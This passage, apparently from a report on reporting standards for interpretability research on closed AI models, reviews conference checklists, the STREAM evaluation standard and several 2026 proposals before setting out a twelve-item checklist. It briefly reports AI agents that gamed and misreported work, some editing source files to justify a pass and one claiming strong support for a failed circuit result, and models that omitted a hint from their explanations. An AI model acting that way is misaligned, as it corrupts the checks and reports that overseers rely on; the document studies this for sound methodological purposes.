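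NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. For the question about sharing code, it accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. Reviewers can't reject a paper simply for missing code unless the code is central to its contribution.

The rule on reproducibility is stricter. Authors don't have to release code, but they must offer some reasonable way to reproduce their results. Under the guidelines, access to a closed model may be limited to some people, such as registered users, but other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

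It isn't clear how this applies to an interpretability paper. Registered users of Claude still can't see its features. Anthropic could publish its code and repeat the experiment on an open model, which would help readers check the method but wouldn't verify the result for Claude. The guidelines would let a reviewer either decide that such a paper offers no path to verification or accept the open-model version. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) is no clearer. It says that papers should come with enough information to reproduce the results, but that this can include a description of the code instead of the code itself.

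The question on computing resources comes closest to a flow count. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the experiments in the paper, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. This is a good question, but authors could answer "yes, about three times as much" without disclosing, for example, that they had looked for features for 50 behaviours and found them for ten.

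NeurIPS also defines NA as either "not applicable" or "not available", and the difference matters when a company reports on its own model. A paper with no steering experiment doesn't need a steering control. But if a paper includes a steering experiment and the company can't or won't describe the control, readers are missing important information. Anyone scoring the paper should leave out the item in the first case and give it a zero in the second.

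Authors can easily mix up the answers on a checklist, as one completed example shows. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. Trott answers NA to the question of whether the paper specifies its training and test details because he didn't train a model. Under the guidelines, NA means that a paper has no experiments, and this one has several. He also answers "no" to the question on safeguards against misuse, explaining that his work poses little risk, but the guidelines prescribe NA in that case.

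Neither slip matters much here. The paper describes its experiments, links to the code and data, and uses small open models that Trott ran on a 2022 Mac laptop, so a reader who doubts the results can rerun the experiments. With a closed model, readers would have to rely much more on the authors' answers.

### What conference checklists changed

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme that combined a checklist, a code submission policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers (Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*). About 75% of the accepted papers included code in their final versions, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*.

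That is a high share for a conference that encouraged authors to provide code but didn't require it. The checklist can't be credited with all of it, because authors who expected strangers to try to reproduce their work had a reason to publish the code anyway. NeurIPS introduced the three measures together, so the total doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The organisers also tried not to alarm companies. Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*, written by a supporter of the 2019 checklist, said nobody was demanding that a company release all its proprietary code and data, and suggested alternatives such as synthetic data. This probably made the checklist easier to adopt, but it let companies withhold whatever they chose.

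*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson et al., 2023) examined a similar checklist using 10,405 anonymous responses from authors who had submitted papers to language-processing conferences. Reporting of several items, including hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), increased after the checklist was introduced. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Only 46% of submissions claimed to release code, and reviewers rated those submissions as more reproducible than the rest.

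These are correlations, with the same weakness as the comparisons between medical journals, and a "yes" is only the authors' own claim. If reviewers do reward "yes" answers, authors also have a reason to answer "yes" in doubtful cases. Medicine has at least a few randomised trials of its checklists, but neither of these sources describes anything comparable for machine learning.

### The dispute over Google Health's breast-screening system

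A dispute in *Nature* showed what can happen when outsiders press a company for more detail. In January 2020, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, by McKinney and colleagues, reported that their system made fewer errors than the original readers of mammograms from Britain and the United States. The team, led by Google Health, didn't release the code, saying it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They argued that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

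Haibe-Kains and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, which *Nature* published that October. They said the team's paper left out its code and important details of how the models were trained. Without these, they argued, other scientists couldn't properly check the system or build on it. They also pointed out that software exists for packaging code so that it runs on other people's machines.

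The Google team replied that regulators tend to treat such software as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could put patients at risk. They also mentioned unresolved liability questions and the need for medical AI to be commercially sustainable. They still didn't release the code, but published an addendum with further technical details.

The critics seem right about the missing details, since the team supplied more of them without releasing its code. The case for releasing the code is less clear. A company can have good reasons to withhold software, but almost any large company could say "our code depends on internal tools" about almost any paper.

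Interpretability papers on closed models are harder for readers to check than Google's mammogram research. A hospital with its own mammograms and a good description of Google's method could train a similar system and see whether it worked, but nobody outside Anthropic can train another Claude 3 Sonnet.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) in August 2025. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to argue that release is safe, often without publishing the questions. Readers then have to judge the claim without seeing all the evidence, as do readers of an interpretability paper about a closed model.

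Three of STREAM's authors wrote separate drafts, building on an earlier checklist by another co-author, and combined them. They revised the result after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The misuse that the test is meant to detect, and a sample question with an answer |
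| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and how closely graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and how testers tried to get its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or highest score, its uncertainty, and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
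| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. A report earns 1 point for meeting the whole minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. (The disclosure score for interpretability papers has the same three levels, but counts them as 2, 1 and 0.)

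The criterion on uncertainty, for example, requires at least a measure such as a confidence interval with its confidence level, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A developer who writes "60% (95% interval 54% to 66%)" gets half a point, and adding "over ten runs" earns the full point. Writing only "60% over ten runs" earns nothing, because the details required for full credit don't count without the minimum. This rule stops developers from collecting points for whichever details they find convenient.

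Some of the criteria would transfer to interpretability almost unchanged. To earn full credit, a developer that used only some of the questions in a longer test must report the original test's length and explain how it chose the subset. An interpretability team could likewise report how it narrowed 50 behaviours to the five in its paper. Another criterion covers results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. A developer that tested no alternatives can still earn full credit by saying so and explaining why.

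STREAM is weaker where it requires disclosure only "where applicable". For example, developers must flag major limitations in a test's relevance to real threats if there are any. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored such a requirement, so the omission may not affect the score. An interpretability checklist that asked for failed attempts only "where applicable" would have the same problem, because readers couldn't tell whether a team that reported no failures had left them out or had none. It is better to require every team to report its number of failed attempts, even if that number is zero.

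STREAM also counts only what is in the model report itself. If a benchmark's creators published human scores in their own paper, the company must repeat those scores in its report to get credit. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. This rule is easy to apply, but it can make a company look more secretive than it is, because a low score may only mean that readers have to search through several documents.

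### Attestation

Some details of these tests are dangerous to publish, so McCaslin and colleagues don't want developers to lose points for leaving them out. A developer can withhold sensitive information if its report confirms that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. The independent party must then publish a statement, called an attestation, about the details it has seen.

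Developers can't use this to excuse every omission. If a developer writes only "We shared our results with a government institute", readers can't tell whether the institute saw the withheld prompts. A more useful statement would be "The institute read all 200 prompts and confirmed that the paper reports the correct number of failures". Readers still wouldn't know whether the prompts were any good, unless the institute had judged that too.

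McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria most likely to involve hazardous information, but developers can use attestation for other criteria when they reasonably believe publication would be against the public interest. The standard is also meant to protect proprietary methods. This matters for interpretability because most of what a company would want to hide, such as the size of its model, is commercially sensitive rather than dangerous. Attestation handles such secrets better than the NeurIPS checklist because someone outside the company has to look at them, but it requires finding an outside party with the time and expertise.

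### Three company reports against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so the average report was probably worse.

For most of the tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst did the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three authors then discussed every judgement, and settled it by majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

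This is a careful procedure, and letting companies point out passages the analysts had missed is an especially good idea. However, all three scorers had helped write STREAM, so the exercise doesn't show whether other people would apply it the same way. McCaslin and colleagues had earlier asked five people to score two reports with a draft of the standard, and clarified the wording afterwards. Reed and colleagues still found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable. Their paper doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed, although STREAM requires such a figure for full credit when people grade a model's answers.

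Reed and colleagues used 23 criteria in their summary instead of 28. They don't explain the difference, but it is probably because some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers and another three when a model does, so only one set of three is counted. Tests that include human scores for comparison also skip the two criteria meant for tests without them. Leaving out these five criteria gives 28 − 3 − 2 = 23.

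Counting the best result from any company on any test, companies fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven. Individual tests did worse than this combined result.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench (biology research), its highest count | 11 of 23 (48%) |
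| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions and a weapons-knowledge proxy, its highest count | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The denominators vary because some criteria don't apply to some tests. The counts also treat partial compliance as full compliance, which makes the reports look more compliant than they are. A hypothetical report combining the three companies' best reporting on each criterion would earn eight full points and eight half points, or 12 out of 23 (52%).

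Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic often left out different things. All three used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse, so each company could have improved its report by copying a competitor.

Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader understood the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, it scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Reed and colleagues point out that one of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test.

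OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the virology test in which the model had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of hiding anything. But a reader of the original report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

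None of the companies provided an example question, full details of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete account of which results would have changed the company's conclusions. Anthropic's report included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons, but without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain which combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. An interpretability paper could provide this information with a pass mark like the one in the five-line steering plan.

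The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the scores can't show whether the standard improves reporting. Finding that out would take a similar assessment of later reports, ideally by people who had no part in writing the standard. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 project, takes a broader approach. It draws on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 10 people, and it includes a tool that checks, among other things, how complete the published documentation is. Applying the tool to 101,843 results from 5,816 models revealed systematic gaps in reporting. The tool can cover far more models than three people using a rubric, but it works from published records, so it can't count experiments that a company never mentioned.

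## Disclosure rules already proposed for interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have begun to propose disclosure rules for their field, and three proposals from 2026 come close to a checklist. None addresses outsiders' inability to inspect the internals of a closed model, though some of their rules would still work for closed models.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

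Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, criticize interpretability papers for making causal claims without stating what must be true for the evidence to justify them. They borrow their remedy from economics, where anyone who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why the people who joined it are comparable with those who didn't. Such a claim is "identified" if the data point to a single answer under the stated assumptions.

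Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it.
3. Include a numbered section of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could disprove it, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
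5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Their slogan is "validation is not identification". Validation means showing that an explanation fits the model's behaviour, for example with a high score on some test. But several explanations may fit equally well, and readers can't tell from the score which one is right.

### The indirect-object circuit

Lin and Liu's main example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an open-weight model from 2019. The study examined how the model completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model ranks "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of such cases. The team traced this to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, a subset of the model's parts responsible for most of the behaviour. Some heads detect the repeated name, others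 steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

To validate the circuit, the team replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average value. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of the gap.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head, and its score was within 0.1 of the full model's. This test alone gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit. However, the smaller one lacked backup heads, which take over when the usual name-copying heads stop working. When the team disabled all the usual ones, the preference dropped by only 5%.

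They therefore added a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. When the team searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap between them reached 3.09, almost as large as the original preference. The paper reports this failure in full.

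*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a related problem with activation patching, or copying activations from one run of a model into another. If a researcher copies activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and the model answers "Paris", the copied activations seem to hold the location. The paper shows that patching along a single direction can produce this kind of result even when the model doesn't use that direction.

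Their toy network illustrates this. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, ignoring the first. An input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. If a researcher then patches in activations from an input of 7, but only along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, each of those numbers rises by 2. The result is (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The patch changes the output by switching on the second number, which is normally always zero. It appears to have found where the network stores its input, but the copy the network uses is in the third number, which hasn't changed.

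The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction in a middle layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching that whole layer slightly increased it. Once the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the effect shrank to 13.5%. Elsewhere in the model, a different direction passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

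Lin and Liu would require researchers who use patching to state the assumption that it doesn't activate dormant pathways, and then to test that assumption or say what would count against it. This is a good rule, but they are unfair to the original circuit paper. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. In fact, the paper reports 26 heads, has a section on the backups, and uses two parallel circuits as its running example of why the 87% isn't enough. Makelov and colleagues don't refute the circuit either, since they rely on it to work out which of their two directions is misleading. Still, Lin and Liu would have found a numbered list of assumptions harder to overlook, which is a decent argument for their proposal.

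### An audit that mostly read abstracts

Lin and Liu picked ten well-known papers to show that the problem is common, and one person coded each paper. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that counted as able to disprove its causal claim, but three offered a partial substitute. Five treated a validation score as evidence for a causal claim.

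One of the ten is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The coder judged that it makes an implicit causal claim, doesn't state its assumptions, includes no such test and treats a validation score as causal support. The judgement about assumptions matters for the secrecy feature. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the features depend on the autoencoder's size, steering the secrecy feature shows that the intervention changes behaviour, but not that "secrecy" is a basic unit of the model.

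The last judgement seems harsh. Lin and Liu's rubric has a middle category for papers that discuss a validation score with caveats, and the abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity* has a caveat about faithfulness. Another coder could reasonably have chosen "partial".

For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Kappa measures how far they agreed beyond what chance would produce.

| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
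|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it includes a test that could prove it wrong | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether it treats a validation score as causal support | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder found a dedicated assumptions section in any of the 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would have missed one in the main text. Lin and Liu call this their robust finding, though it is almost no evidence that such sections are missing. The actual evidence comes from the ten papers whose main text one person searched.

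Lin and Liu admit most of the audit's limits. They chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. The number of papers that treat a validation score as causal support is 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how they settle disagreements. When another coder reviewed the 30 records, agreement with the stricter set of labels on the disclosure of assumptions was only 0.08 (kappa).

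They argue that the low agreement supports their case, because it shows papers don't state assumptions in a form readers can easily recognise. This may be partly right, but a vague rubric would produce the same disagreement. The assessors of animal studies at *PLOS ONE* had similar trouble with the unit of analysis. The coders agreed least on "Does the paper disclose its assumptions?", which is a concern for anyone writing a checklist. A question such as "How many prompts did the team try?" should be easier to score.

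Other papers make related requests. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says researchers should specify which changes to the model would test a claim, and which alternatives their measurements can't tell apart. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes "mechanism cards", short appendices that list the assumptions behind a claimed mechanism. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

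### Guidelines that keep changing

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) are more wary of fixed lists in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, published at the language-processing conference ACL. The paper opens with two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same neural network behaviour in contradictory ways. A third study found both explanations partly correct, but the first two studies had used methods that made their results impossible to compare directly.

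Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, small corrections and other results that don't fit in a paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, debate them openly and could revise them at any time. For example, someone might propose a guideline to run a particular test, and it might lose support when someone finds a flaw in the study behind it.

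The guidelines are not meant to be a definitive test of quality, because a study that passes a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor". An example in the appendix shows how this could happen. A simple tool asks a language model whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence on ten points. A toy account of the indirect-object circuit passed eight, including one labelled "not cherry-picked". But an explanation can't show that its examples weren't cherry-picked unless it says how many examples the team tried.

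Their more detailed audits need much more than a written explanation. In one invented case, auditors examine a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. They collect the exact version of the model, the code and the prompts, and reproduce the main result. They then find that several parts of the model that the study called important matter under its chosen measure of success but not under another, and they reject the study's central claim. For a closed model, only the developer could run this audit, but it could help readers by publishing results under both measures.

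Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability research suits an open platform because it doesn't rely heavily on closed academic or industrial structures. This is true of work on GPT-2 but much less so of work on Claude.

### Rerunning the research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that reads a project's report, reruns its code and fills in a yes-or-no checklist. The checklist covers, for instance, whether the conclusions match the results, whether the main results come with some measure of uncertainty, and whether a fresh run gives figures within 5% of the original. The team tested the system on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers.

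Human experts found 87 failures in these projects. The system caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. It agreed with the experts on over 80% of judgements, but agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that couldn't run the code, including one that saw only the final report. The comparison is limited because only one expert reviewed each project and all three experts helped write the paper. Even so, the drop is a warning for anyone who scores papers on closed models, because an outside reader is in much the same position as the version that saw only the report.

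In one project, an AI agent reported that a measure of its circuit's accuracy was 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention and the human expert had also missed. The selection made the result worse, so it doesn't appear to be deliberate cherry-picking, but the report still lacked a flow count. Bai and colleagues could find the omission because they had the code. With a closed model, readers would have to rely on someone disclosing it.

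An AI agent that already knows the expected answer may "replicate" it without learning anything from the experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer from GPT-5 that lists the published heads of the indirect-object circuit but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. In Bai and colleagues' test of this task, a research agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance. In early runs, the evaluating agents sometimes edited source files to justify a pass.

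Running the code also can't show whether a feature has a good name. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reproducing the labelling process will matter more than reproducing the code. This seems right for the secrecy feature, because its numbers could all be correct even if "confidentiality" is the better label.

### Too early, too restrictive or just for show?

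Lan and colleagues support drafting standards now, though some researchers think interpretability is too young for them. They argue that early drafts will expose disagreements, that the field will be harder to organise later, and that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to outlast particular techniques. Lin and Liu say they are only asking authors to state what their methods already assume, not imposing a theory of causation.

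The objection has some force against rules about which test to run. If a conference had required activation patching along single directions in 2022, it would have encouraged the mistake that Makelov and colleagues found. The objection is much weaker against rules that require teams to report counts, because readers will still want to know whether a team tried 10 prompts or 1,000, however researchers end up defining a feature.

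Another worry is that standards will restrict creative work. Lan and colleagues propose to keep requirements minimal and drop any that prove arbitrary. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims, which is reasonable but easy to exploit. Authors could delete the word "causes", write that a feature "drives" or "underlies" deception, and leave readers with the same impression. Eight of the ten abstracts in the first audit already made only implicit causal claims. A rule about counts avoids this problem if it applies regardless of the verb used. It doesn't stop anyone from exploring, and the main inconvenience is keeping a log.

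The most serious objection is that authors will paste in boilerplate. Every patching paper could include the sentence "We assume that our intervention does not activate parallel pathways", whether or not anyone had checked. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, and provide templates for authors. In medicine, reminders to reviewers and writing templates did little. Authors can't fill in a count with a sentence copied from another paper, though they can still invent or fudge the number.

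### What the proposals leave out

Suppose a company builds attribution graphs for 60 prompts, gets readable graphs for 15, and publishes three of them. It declares a causal claim, names its method, lists its assumptions, explains what would disprove each one, and discusses what would follow if they failed. The company meets all five of Lin and Liu's requirements without telling readers that 45 of the 60 graphs were unreadable.

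Lan and colleagues come closer with guidelines for researchers to test random or full sets of data and "report negative cases". But the company could add two unreadable graphs to an appendix and claim to have reported negative cases. Readers would then know that the method sometimes fails, but not that it failed on 75% of the prompts.

| | Lin and Liu | Lan and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
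| Flow count | No requirement | Negative cases, but no totals | No item, though rerunning code can expose a selection |
| Failure rate of the method | No requirement | No requirement | No item; the checklist records failures to reproduce |
| Statement of what is withheld | No requirement | No requirement | No item; missing code can count as a failure |
| Use on a closed model | Authors can comply without releasing the model | Written guidelines apply, but full audits need the model | Needs runnable code and the model |

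These proposals have no rule on withheld details, which is understandable because they mostly address research that others can rerun, but the gap leads to odd results for companies. Bai and colleagues' system marked down one human-written project because code for two of its published experiments was missing. A developer that withheld code on purpose, explained why and let an outside institute inspect it could receive the same mark as a team that forgot to upload a file. STREAM's attestation rules handle this better.

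However, reporting counts doesn't replace Lin and Liu's assumptions. Even if the company reported all 60 prompts, the 45 failures and everything it withheld, the three published graphs could still describe a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

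## Twelve items for a minimum checklist

The twelve-item checklist is a new proposal. No journal, conference or company has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether papers improve when authors fill it in. Most of its parts come from elsewhere, such as the flow count from CONSORT (2025) and the questions about grading from STREAM.

Each item on the list had to expose an error that an outsider with a paid account couldn't detect. A stranger also had to be able to score the item from the paper alone, and a developer had to be able to answer it without releasing the model.

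| | Item | Error it exposes | Main precedent | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type of claim, model version and layers | A correlation presented as a cause, or a result from one version applied to another | Lin and Liu; STREAM | Unreleased versions |
| 2 | Which analyses the team planned beforehand | A prediction written after the result | CONSORT; preregistration | Research plans |
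| 3 | Flow count | A few successes picked from many attempts | CONSORT | Which behaviours worry the company |
| 4 | Rule for choosing the examples shown | The best cases presented as typical | STREAM | Very little |
| 5 | Failure rate | A method that rarely works | NeurIPS question on failed runs | Weaknesses of an in-house tool |
| 6 | Replacement error | An explanation that leaves out much of the model | Sparse autoencoder papers | Some performance figures |
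| 7 | Accuracy of labels or readouts on unseen data, and who graded them | A label that fits only the examples it came from | STREAM | Grading prompts |
| 8 | Size of intervention effects, number of trials and side effects | One striking transcript, or general damage to the model | CONSORT | Ways to make the model misbehave |
| 9 | Controls and simple baselines | An effect that almost any push would produce | Lan and colleagues | A cheap method that works as well |
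| 10 | Uncertainty, with the unit of repetition | Many measurements of one prompt counted as many experiments | CONSORT; STREAM | Very little |
| 11 | The same method on an open-weight model, or raw examples | A method that works only for its inventors | MIAME; NeurIPS | Code and prompts |
| 12 | What the company withholds, why, and who outside has seen it | Silent omissions | STREAM | That certain secrets exist |

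A paper scores 0, 1 or 2 points on each item. As in STREAM, the details that earn the second point count only if the paper also meets the item's minimum requirement.

| | Minimum for 1 point | Also needed for 2 points | A typical 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact version and the layers (relative depth is enough) | Whether the claim is about a cause or only a correlation | "A recent model" |
| 2 | Which analyses the team planned | A link to a dated plan | No word on when the team chose its tests |
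| 3 | How many prompts, behaviours or features the team examined | How many it excluded, with reasons, and how many it reported | "We tried many prompts" |
| 4 | The rule for choosing examples | A random sample, or a statement of how typical the examples are | Examples with no rule |
| 5 | The share of attempts that failed | A definition of failure that someone else could apply | "The method sometimes fails" |
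| 6 | How much of the activations the reconstruction captures | How much worse the model performs when it runs on the reconstruction | A diagram with no error figure |
| 7 | Accuracy on data that played no part in writing the labels | The share of real cases missed, and who or what did the grading | A few convincing examples |
| 8 | The size of the effect and the number of trials | The strength as applied, and the side effects | One transcript |
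| 9 | The result of at least one control or baseline | How the team built each one, and a statement that the list is complete | "Controls behaved as expected" |
| 10 | An interval or standard error for the main result | What the team repeated, and how many times | A single average |
| 11 | The code, or a selection of raw examples | The method working on an open-weight model, or every raw example behind the main claim | "Available on request" |
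| 12 | What the company withholds | Why, and either an attestation or an admission that nobody outside has seen it | Silence |

On items 2, 8, 9 and 10, a plain statement that the team skipped the step also scores 2. If a paper says "We ran no controls", there is nothing more to disclose about them. "We didn't count the failures" scores 0 on item 5, because the failures still happened and readers don't know how many there were.

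### The claim

Item 1 requires authors to classify their own claims because other people find it hard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study that compared the strength of the wording with the strength of the method for 186 claims from 50 papers. The team had to decide how to classify hedged phrases such as "may encode", and treated them as unhedged claims, with less confidence in the classification. Language models classified the claims, and a check of 43 against the original papers found that 16% needed correction. An author could remove the ambiguity by writing "We claim that raising this feature causes the model to lie."

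The exact model version matters because companies often study a pre-release snapshot. McCaslin and colleagues require developers to say whether any version they tested is identical to the one they deployed.

CONSORT has useful wording for item 2. It requires trial reports to include important changes to the trial, including "any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified", and the reasons for them. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example of similar reporting in interpretability. The study split its questions into development, selection and test sets, and fixed every method, control and decision rule before anyone read the decisive test data. The paper reports all three methods it tried, including two abandoned during development. A description like this scores 1 if there is no dated public plan.

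### Selection

A team that keeps trying prompts until one works has a stopping rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Under CONSORT, a trial report should say why the trial stopped, and item 3 serves the same purpose by calling for the number of attempts. Each steering strength tried counts as an attempt. Eftekharizadeh refused to keep raising the strength until the model's text changed, reasoning that this would also be a search.

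Item 4 is separate because a paper can give accurate totals and still illustrate them with its best cases. Bai and colleagues describe a project in which an AI agent studied how models follow instructions in several languages. The agent reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron, but a human expert found that the figure came from the translation task alone and wasn't the average across the full task. "We picked the clearest examples" is an acceptable rule for this item and earns 1.

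Items 3 and 5 overlap, and someone could reasonably merge them. They are separate because an exclusion isn't always a failure. If the model refuses to answer a prompt, the team may have to drop that prompt, but the refusal isn't evidence against the attribution graph.

A paper needs to state how it defines failure, because several definitions are defensible and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a team draws 60 graphs. One researcher can plausibly explain 45 of them, but a second researcher, working independently, gives matching explanations for only 20. The failure rate is 25% if failure means that the first researcher has no plausible explanation, and 67% if it means that the two researchers have no matching explanation.

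### Measurement

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well but miss most of the features that produced them, so good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it looks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

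This means that reporting that an autoencoder explains 71% of the variance can't establish that a particular feature is real. We can't conclude that Anthropic's autoencoders missed 90% of the features in Claude, because nobody knows what Claude's true features are. The variance figure is still useful, but item 6 gives the second point only for running the model on the reconstruction, because the missing 29% might be noise or what the model needs for the task.

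Item 7 covers the feature's label. Lan and colleagues recommend checking recall, the share of real cases on which a feature is active, because accuracy can be high even when the feature misses many of them. If 5% of passages are deceptive, a feature that never activates is 95% accurate at detecting deception but misses every case.

The paper also has to state who or what did the grading. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. That evidence is about answers and may not apply to feature labels, but readers would still want to know if Claude had graded explanations of Claude.

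### Causal evidence

Under CONSORT, a trial report should give the treatment's effect in both absolute and relative terms (for yes-or-no outcomes), all harms in each group, and the treatment as patients actually received it. All of this applies to steering too. If steering with a feature raises the rate of lying from 1% to 3%, saying that it "triples" lying is accurate but leaves out that the absolute increase is two percentage points. If it also makes a third of the answers unreadable, that casts doubt on the feature's label.

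The size of the change an intervention actually makes to the activations also matters. Eftekharizadeh scaled every direction to the same length, but the resulting changes still differed in size. This can happen when an intervention removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction, because removing a direction the model uses heavily changes the activations more. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that this difference weakened the one result in the study that had passed its control.

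The same study gives the best argument for item 9. Three small open models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made them 64–68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models were still using their internal record of the hint while they wrote the explanations.

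In the strongest case, the study found a direction that predicted the hint very well. Changing the activations along it had a clear effect, larger than that of a comparable random direction in all three repetitions. The study also ran a control that many papers would have skipped. It fitted a second direction in exactly the same way after scrambling the record of which hint went with which question. This second direction should have contained no information about the hint, but changing the activations along it reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

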